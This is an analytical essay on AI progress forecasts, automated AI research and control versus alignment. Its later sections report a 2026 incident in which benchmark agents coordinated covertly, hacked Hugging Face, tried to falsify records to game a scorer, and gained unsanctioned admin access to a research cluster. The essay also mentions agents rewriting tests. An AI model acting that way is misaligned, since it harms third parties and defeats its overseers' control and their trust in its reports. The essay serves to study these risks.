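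AI has improved quickly at errands, at least in tests. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80 percent on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, such as shopping and meal planning, up from 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. But both camps had expected AI to score well on benchmark versions of errands, and had doubts about its performance on real ones.

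Kapoor and colleagues tested an agent in the real world by asking it to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant filling in forms, publishing a privacy policy and waiting for Apple's review. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but the agent was at fault only once, when it couldn't find login details it already had.

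But the agent's records show that it made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Recording only a pass would have hidden both faults, while the agent might have failed an ordinary benchmark because of a login step that Apple requires a person to complete. This was a single run, so it shows that an agent could do the job but not how often it would. In their survey of similar experiments, the researchers also found that agents are still much worse at working from what is on a screen than at working with text, which makes tasks such as booking flights harder for them.

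### What programmers produce

Narayanan and Kapoor say the only sure way to find out whether an AI product is useful is to build it and test it with professionals. Programmers have provided the most evidence, because they adopted AI early and their software records what they do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests its engineers completed. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before they are added to the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

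AI didn't cause all of the increase. He and his colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after taking up AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave smaller increases that could have been due to chance, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. The company placed no limit on how much its staff could use the tools, so other firms might gain less.

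A count of pull requests may also fail to measure what it is meant to, since programmers with a target could split their work into smaller pieces. They don't seem to have done so, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the increase did strain the review process. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as automated review took over. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but doesn't show that the extra code was worth having.

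*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180 percent more sets of code changes, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace.

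Their explanation is that people still do the later stages, such as review and release, and that more code is a poor substitute for this work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when neither can replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In a simple case where code and human effort start in equal amounts and have equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would, at that elasticity, raise the output of that stage by only about 26 percent.

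These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that later stages hold back the gains from better AI. They fit less well with the essay's 2025 remark that AI's effect on software engineering appeared modest, since 30 percent more releases would be a large gain in most industries. Demirer and colleagues leave out software that companies write for their own use. The limit they found could loosen if AI takes over more of the reviewing.

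### How large the gap is

The AI Futures Project accepts that benchmark scores exaggerate real-world usefulness, but thinks the gap is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. It regards RE-Bench and HCAST as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation. RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems, and HCAST is a collection of software tasks that METR has used for its time horizons. A good argument for this view is that AI research involves a lot of coding and many experiments with measurable results, so these tests resemble the job more closely than the bar exam resembles legal practice.

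Companies have begun to publish figures that help measure the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents succeeded at 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates from such data that the 80 percent horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

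Some of that difference comes from how the tasks were timed. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be only three- or fourfold. Even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI's horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam replies that the gap is growing, because horizons on OpenAI's real tasks have lengthened much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the benchmarks overstate the speed of AI progress as well as its current level.

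METR has tried to make its tests more like real research. Its November update, presented in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

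However, AI may not need good judgement to speed up research if people supply it and AI does much of the rest. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that the use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

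## Whether AI that does AI research breaks the pattern

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change mainly because institutions such as hospitals, courts and factories take a long time to adapt. An AI company that uses its own models to do its research faces little of this delay, because it needs nobody's permission and already employs the experts. The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement its "key point of disagreement" with Narayanan and Kapoor, and complains that their essay treats it as a side issue.

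Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI self-improvement to overturn their view, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. In a joint statement in *Asterisk*, they and the *AI 2027* team noted that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research as fast as possible. *AI 2027* predicts that this will produce very rapid gains. Narayanan and Kapoor think other shortages, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold progress back.

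### The scenario, step by step

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and gives a "progress multiplier" for each stage. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve only about five times as fast.

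The last two multipliers in the table come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which explains the reasoning behind the later part of the scenario.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Build and run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperform every human coder, much faster | 4 |
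| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human advice | 10 |
| August 2027 | Match the best human researchers at all AI research, much faster | 25 |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human AI researcher, even at human speed | 50 |
| November 2027 | Do AI research vastly better than any human | 250 |
| December 2027 | Do every cognitive task far better than any human | 2,000 |

In January 2027, OpenBrain's model is still weak at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Three quarters of the company's scientists are better at it, so each researcher manages a team of AIs. In February, Chinese spies steal the model, which gives OpenBrain and the American government a strong reason not to slow down.

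Two inventions then produce the superhuman coder of March. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers, which carry far more information than words but which people can't read. The other is a training loop. OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies of it, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learned in a similar way. Such loops work well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut work well enough to learn from it, and much of the rest of the scenario depends on this assumption.

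In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is only part of research. The company uses its new coders to build exercises that train its models' research taste. By June 2027, when a human researcher suggests an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. By September, 300,000 copies of a newer model are thinking about 50 times as fast as people.

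Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the later steps would take people without AI's help or extra computing power. Their central estimates are four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best researchers, 19 more to reach one that is vastly better than those researchers, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. They then simulate the same steps with AI speeding up the work. The first two steps take slightly less than four months each and the last takes two months, which reduces the total from more than a century to less than a year.

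These numbers are much less certain than they look. The 80 percent range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. For the multiplier of 25, one method gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They relied instead on two methods based on small surveys, which gave 24 and 26. One survey covered eight of their friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and another covered five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast depends heavily on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

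### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about changes to its forecast dates contained substantial errors. The forecasts are easy to confuse because the group predicts several milestones and its members disagree about each one.

Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. When the group published AI 2027, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

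AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* separately forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The scenario dates this to March 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's central settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had given January 2027 if AI's time horizons grew at an increasing rate, or September 2028 if they grew at a steady rate.

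The group attributes the change mostly to better modelling, not new evidence. The forecast moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years come from expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model ignored that improvements get harder to find, and a bug made it overstate how much early AI would help. Another year comes from counting the computing power that experiments need. Both corrections bring the forecast closer to critics' arguments about bottlenecks.

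The group now also forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By that update, from August 2026, the group's forecasts had again moved slightly earlier.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

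Suppose AI speeds up some of the work of research and leaves the rest as slow as before. If *f* is the share of the work that it speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go overall. If AI does 80 percent of the work 100 times as fast, research goes 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 5 times as fast, because the other fifth of the work would take as long as before. If AI did 99 percent of the work, the limit would be 100 times. People who disagree about whether AI can do four fifths of research or nearly all of it therefore also disagree about whether progress could become five times as fast or a hundred times as fast.

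Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the basic point. They assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about five times as fast, which is what the formula gives if coding is about 80 percent of the work. They reach the number differently, though. They expect a company with almost unlimited coders to reorganise everything else. It could give all its computing power to one team at a time, because the team would have its next experiment ready as soon as the last one finished. It could also run smaller experiments and stop failing ones early. This is a good reason to think the slow part of the work wouldn't stay fixed, although the formula assumes it would.

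Computing power is the most important part of the remainder. If everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast and the company bought no more computers, each person would have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per hour of work to about 22 percent of its normal rate, so 30 times the speed would bring only about seven times the progress. Their estimate rests partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose answers they adjusted because work at leading companies needs more computing power.

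Much larger speed-ups require AI to choose and run experiments far better than people do. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes what a 2,500-fold speed-up might take. AI could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half the experiments, and use one twenty-fifth of the computing power. These gains multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

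Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better than the best people at choosing experiments. Their survey suggests that a company would progress about three times as fast if all its staff chose experiments as well as its best employee rather than its median one. That gap among people is weak evidence that AI could be a thousand times better than the best of them. They also argue that returns don't seem to fall sharply among the best researchers, and that nothing suggests people are close to the limit. Their argument therefore depends, like the forecasting and persuasion predictions, on how far it is possible to surpass human performance.

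### Whether the loop would speed up

Bostrom's equation left open whether improvement gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate this by asking how long it takes to double the boost that AI gives to research. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *bⁿ*) / (1 − *b*)

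Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If *b* is 0.7, roughly the value in the original model, ten doublings take less than ten months, and all later doublings together would add little more than a week, though physical limits would end the process before then. If *b* is 1.2, ten doublings take about six and a half years, and each one takes longer than the last.

In the *AI 2027* group's December 2025 model, the central value of *b* is 1.2. This counts only improvements in research taste after AI has taken over all AI research, and leaves out better coding and additional computers. On that measure, an accelerating loop is no longer the central case. But 38 percent of the simulations still have one, and 17 percent are at least as aggressive as the original model. After allowing for things the model leaves out, such as AI designing better hardware, Lifland gives a 30 percent chance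 that superintelligence follows an automated coder within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it follows within three.

### The limits in the essay

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons why research might not speed up much. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the technique behind every current chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this may be happening again, since one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade despite well-known limitations. New methods can also be expensive to test, and AI companies have begun to share less of what they learn.

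The AI Futures Project replies that AI research could become conformist, as anything could, but that it has been going very fast so far. This reply is a little hasty, because automation could make the conformity worse. If a laboratory is staffed by 300,000 copies of one model, they may all have the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this in their own forecast, where they guess that a lack of diversity could reduce the speed-up from a superhuman researcher by anywhere from 5% to about 75%.

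The AI Futures Project argues that research can reduce the amount of real-world data an AI needs. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and the group asks how good at learning a model would have to become to extract something useful from them. Those conversations may be enough to learn what people want from a chatbot, but they are less likely to be enough to learn whether a drug works or a reorganisation succeeded, because people seldom go back and tell the chatbot what happened.

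Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument doesn't depend on any of these limits. They say it holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because developing products and getting people to adopt them would still take time. In his 2026 keynote, published on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously but that he was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

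This argument is persuasive about most jobs, but less so about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it, not developing it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its most capable models from the public for months while hundreds of thousands of copies run inside the company. Using the models internally is also a form of deployment, even without customers. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to conceding this in the joint statement, where they agreed that rapid gains made in secret could be catastrophic.

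### What AI research looked like in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of figures that AI companies published about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people and may never do so. The increase in code is a poor measure of the speed of research. Similarly, the extra code on GitHub led to a much smaller increase in released software.

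In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, reporting that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share has risen very fast, but it might not have sped up research much yet. By the formula, if Claude did that 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 percent faster. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger.

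Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is consistent with both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *AI 2027*, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 2 only around the end of the year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take on a gradually larger role in AI research.

OpenAI said on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its employees still set the research priorities,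 so the intern resembles the scenario's January 2027 AI, which is good at carrying out experiments but weaker at choosing them.

Some researchers think AI could soon do more of the work. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a joint paper on the subject. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026) reports that the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations work best for tasks with a clear measure of success and may not hold for choosing what to study.

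Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate from careful studies, repeated about every six months, of how much AI speeds up coding. He guesses that by the time AI makes coding ten or a hundred times faster, it will also be getting much better at research taste. If so, *f* could rise towards 1 soon after AI takes over the coding. Otherwise, a company could have all the code it wants and still depend on a few hundred people to decide what is worth trying.

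One small independent experiment has tested this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the people who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on the same question, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The word "yet" is reasonable because the agents could already do the engineering, which used to be programmers' work.

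## Tool or agent

A tool does what its user directs, while an agent chooses its own steps toward a goal. The AI systems that redid the research behind two unpublished papers fit neither description well, because people gave them the questions and the systems worked out the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool, while people who hold the superintelligence view expect it to become an agent. In arguing over which word fits, the two sides often treat three separate questions as one.

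One is how long a system can work without supervision. This is a matter of degree, and it does little by itself to distinguish an agent from a tool, since a dishwasher, which nobody considers an agent, works unsupervised for two hours.

Another is whether describing the system by a goal helps to predict what it will do. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests. Someone who thinks the agent follows instructions expects it to fix the program, while someone who thinks it is trying to make the tests pass expects it to rewrite the tests instead if that is easier. If agents sometimes do rewrite the tests, describing them by that goal is useful, whatever is happening inside them.

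People also ask who is responsible for what the system does. Laws and institutions decide this, and they don't have to base it on what the system can do. An airline is responsible for its autopilot even though the autopilot flies most of the route. Similarly, an AI system's owner could be liable for its actions even if it worked alone for a week toward a goal nobody intended.

### The proposal to build only tools

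Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the distinction central to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that its researchers assumed advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky thought a far more general AI could work like Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driver free to ignore it. A tool and an agent might both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would show its user the action, the likely results and some alternatives.

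Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. He argued that a driver can judge a route because everyone understands what makes a route good, but a plan to eliminate a disease might have consequences no person could follow. The AI would have to choose a few facts to display, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about. Getting an AI to know and respect that is much of the alignment problem. Karnofsky's design therefore works best on problems whose answers people can check, where they least need a very capable AI.

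In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that even if tools were safer, developers and their customers would turn them into agents. Waiting for a person to approve each step slows a system down, so a trading firm that removes the approvals will outcompete one that keeps them. An agent can also learn better than a tool because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. Language models have followed this path so far. They became popular as chatbots that answered questions, much like Karnofsky's tool, and companies now sell them as agents.

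Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought AI could become superhuman without becoming a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a computer chip, and another might check the design for faults. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could do, including developing new services, although none would have long-term plans. Drexler is more optimistic about capability than Narayanan and Kapoor, but he reaches a similar conclusion about control. His picture depends on the services remaining separate.

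### Mental words for machines

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A programmer would label a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then treat the label as evidence that the program understood. McDermott suggested using a meaningless label such as "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone of that.

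Kokotajlo's description of current models is a good case for this test. Prospect quotes him telling the New York Times, "We're catching our AIs lying, and we're pretty sure they knew". Without the mental words, the claim is that a model gave an answer that conflicted with information it had used or stated elsewhere, which researchers can check. "Lying" adds that the model meant to mislead someone, and that needs separate evidence. But a description like "it is trying to hide a mistake" may predict quite well what a program will do next, which a neutral label like "G0034" can't do.

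Fenoglio (2026) makes a more sweeping complaint in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that it is a category mistake to attribute agency or goals to language models. In his account, a person who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and faces consequences if the claim is wrong. A language model can produce the same sentence, but only people judge whether it is correct and answer for it. Fenoglio thinks this holds however capable the models become, though he leaves open whether future institutions could change it. He concludes that alignment means building constraints into human institutions rather than getting two agents to share a goal.

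This is a persuasive answer to who is responsible. But a model that can't bear responsibility can still do things like delete a database, and the argument is much less help in predicting what a system will do, because Fenoglio deliberately sets aside behaviour as evidence.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment. In their Knight Institute essay, they complain that discussions of control concentrate on two extremes: relying on alignment alone, which leaves safety decisions to the AI, and having a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation. In the second case, either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival. Gwern makes much the same argument about human approval, but Narayanan and Kapoor see many options between the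 two extremes.

Most of these options come from older kinds of engineering. Monitoring lets people step in when a system starts to behave unexpectedly. The principle of "least privilege" limits a system to the access it needs for its task. A fail-safe returns a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. All of these can work even if the AI has the wrong goals.

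Narayanan and Kapoor also think that even a better-trained model will often lack the information to tell whether a request is harmful, which limits what alignment can do. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. They treat deception by AI as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and advances in AI make deception easier to detect as well as to commit.

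Narayanan and Kapoor expect control of AI to come mostly from market forces, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and ended up leaving the business. But Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence. They accept that regulation has to support the market, and that the market failed with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. The argument is also weaker for AI that a company uses or tests internally, because customers have no chance to reject it.

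The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. The group accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but doubts that it will.

The group explains why control would then fail with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who says a good password is probably enough unless the attacker is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will help. Ordinary security assumes that attackers have limited resources, that they can't overturn the legal system, and that some parts of the defence, such as a spam filter, are certainly on the defender's side. Spy agencies can't make that last assumption, so however good their computer security is, they also check whether their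 employees are loyal. The group thinks a superintelligence would call for the same approach, and compares loyalty checks to alignment.

The analogy is useful because it identifies the assumptions that control depends on. It also assumes that AI will become as formidable as Mossad, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Besides relying on loyalty, spy agencies limit what each employee can see in case someone is disloyal, which is another use of least privilege.

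In their joint statement in *Asterisk* in November 2025, the two sides agreed on more than this argument suggests. They wrote that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence. Both sides would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give it too little power to cause a catastrophe. They also agreed that current AI must not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. The *AI 2027* side added that it might make sense to hand over important decisions later, once developers have rigorously shown that a system is aligned or under adequate control. The remaining disagreement is about strong AGI. The *AI 2027* side expects other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman,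 which would make alignment essential.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Most of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

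Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at the safety group Redwood Research, trace the attack to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires. The agents soon learned to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read about the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

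In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 percent of those active on the board at the time quickly joined in. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. They tried to falsify records of their work, but they did so to fool the scorer.

These findings may be unreliable. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

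### Two readings of the attack

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the incident "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators said they personally saw it as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Much about the attack supports this reading. No person directed it, and some agents had large enough budgets to run for many days. The agents divided up the work, and when one agent's run ended, others continued its projects. In the joint statement, both sides expected that AI before strong AGI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Days of unsupervised hacking count against that expectation, even though the agents got nothing they were looking for.

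The goal of passing the test also predicts much of what the agents did, including their choice of target. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which makes little sense if they were only trying to pass. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the model having the same fixed goal in every setting.

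Others blame the incident on bad engineering and poor oversight. Willison (2026) signals this in his title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes that OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and cites security experts who thought the model might not have been able to "go rogue" without a flaw in the test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI also hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for its public products, or the monitors that read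 a model's written reasoning.

All this explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them did. The instruction to act like a hacker isn't enough to explain it, because the agents were also told to use only one specified weakness in their target. In its published reasoning, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and gave reaching a solution as grounds to continue. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models hadn't known they were hacking. Such reasoning may not reveal the real causes of a model's behaviour, but it does show that the relevant information was available to the model.

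Neither reading explains where the tendency came from. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced it. The agreement with OpenAI excluded this question from Wijk and colleagues' investigation, so the only account comes from OpenAI. The company found that complex cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced it. It thinks the unauthorised messages developed from training in which agents learned to work in teams. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

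### From many agents to one swarm

News reports soon described the agents as a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) examines how thousands of separate messages became a story with a single main character. The title comes from an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels descend on Mount Hermon and swear an oath. The oath turns a crowd into a group at one moment, which makes the story easy to follow, but the agents' records contain no such moment. Their organisation grew out of small acts, such as copying another agent's way of labelling messages or accepting a task.

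A simple account of the attack on Hugging Face would also have a ringleader. An agent that handed out hundreds of assignments wasn't the main coordinator, though it is the obvious candidate.

The agents' own rules influenced later agents, so Grinbaum doesn't think reporters invented the group. One agent agreed to an experiment that might end its run, then tried to delay it, and went ahead after another agent reminded it of its commitment. Grinbaum calls this authority, in the limited sense that agents treated the group's demands as reasons to act. He denies that it makes the group a person or able to bear responsibility. He worries that if readers blame a "rogue AI collective", the people who designed and supervised the system will receive less scrutiny.

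Fenoglio's account supports the same conclusion about blame. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO", although that agent could not give permission. The incident is harder to reconcile with Fenoglio's claim that the standing of an AI's output depends entirely on how people take it up. Hugging Face's servers ran the agents' commands without anyone having to read or accept them, though Fenoglio can answer that an output's standing differs from its effect.

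### Whether control would have worked

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended monitoring and least privilege fifteen months before the attack, and OpenAI's findings largely support their advice. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test may be generous, because OpenAI had improved some of its monitoring with hindsight. The monitoring also depends on models reasoning in words that people can read, and the fictional company in *AI 2027* gives up readable reasoning to make its models more capable.

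Market forces did less to prevent the harm. The model had no customers who could leave, and it harmed another company before OpenAI faced any consequences. OpenAI says its response has since delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

The Knight Institute essay also contains a prediction that only partly fits the incident. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that training an agent to maximise a single score over a long period is notorious for producing misaligned behaviour. Their example, which OpenAI's report also uses, was a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. They expected such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. The July agents were ineffective, as they spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, but they still harmed Hugging Face.

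Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch this kind of behaviour early, because a system must work reliably in minor roles before they give it important ones. The attack happened during an early test of this kind. A test that can damage another company needs strict controls of its own, but OpenAI had applied fewer controls to this one than to its products.

The incident doesn't show whether control would hold against a superintelligence. Existing methods could apparently have stopped these agents, and the AI Futures Project would also expect that at this stage. But the incident does reveal a gap in the agreement that AI must not run critical systems. On July 19, six days after the period the outside investigators studied, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though nobody had decided to give them control of it.

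## AI as a social and cultural technology

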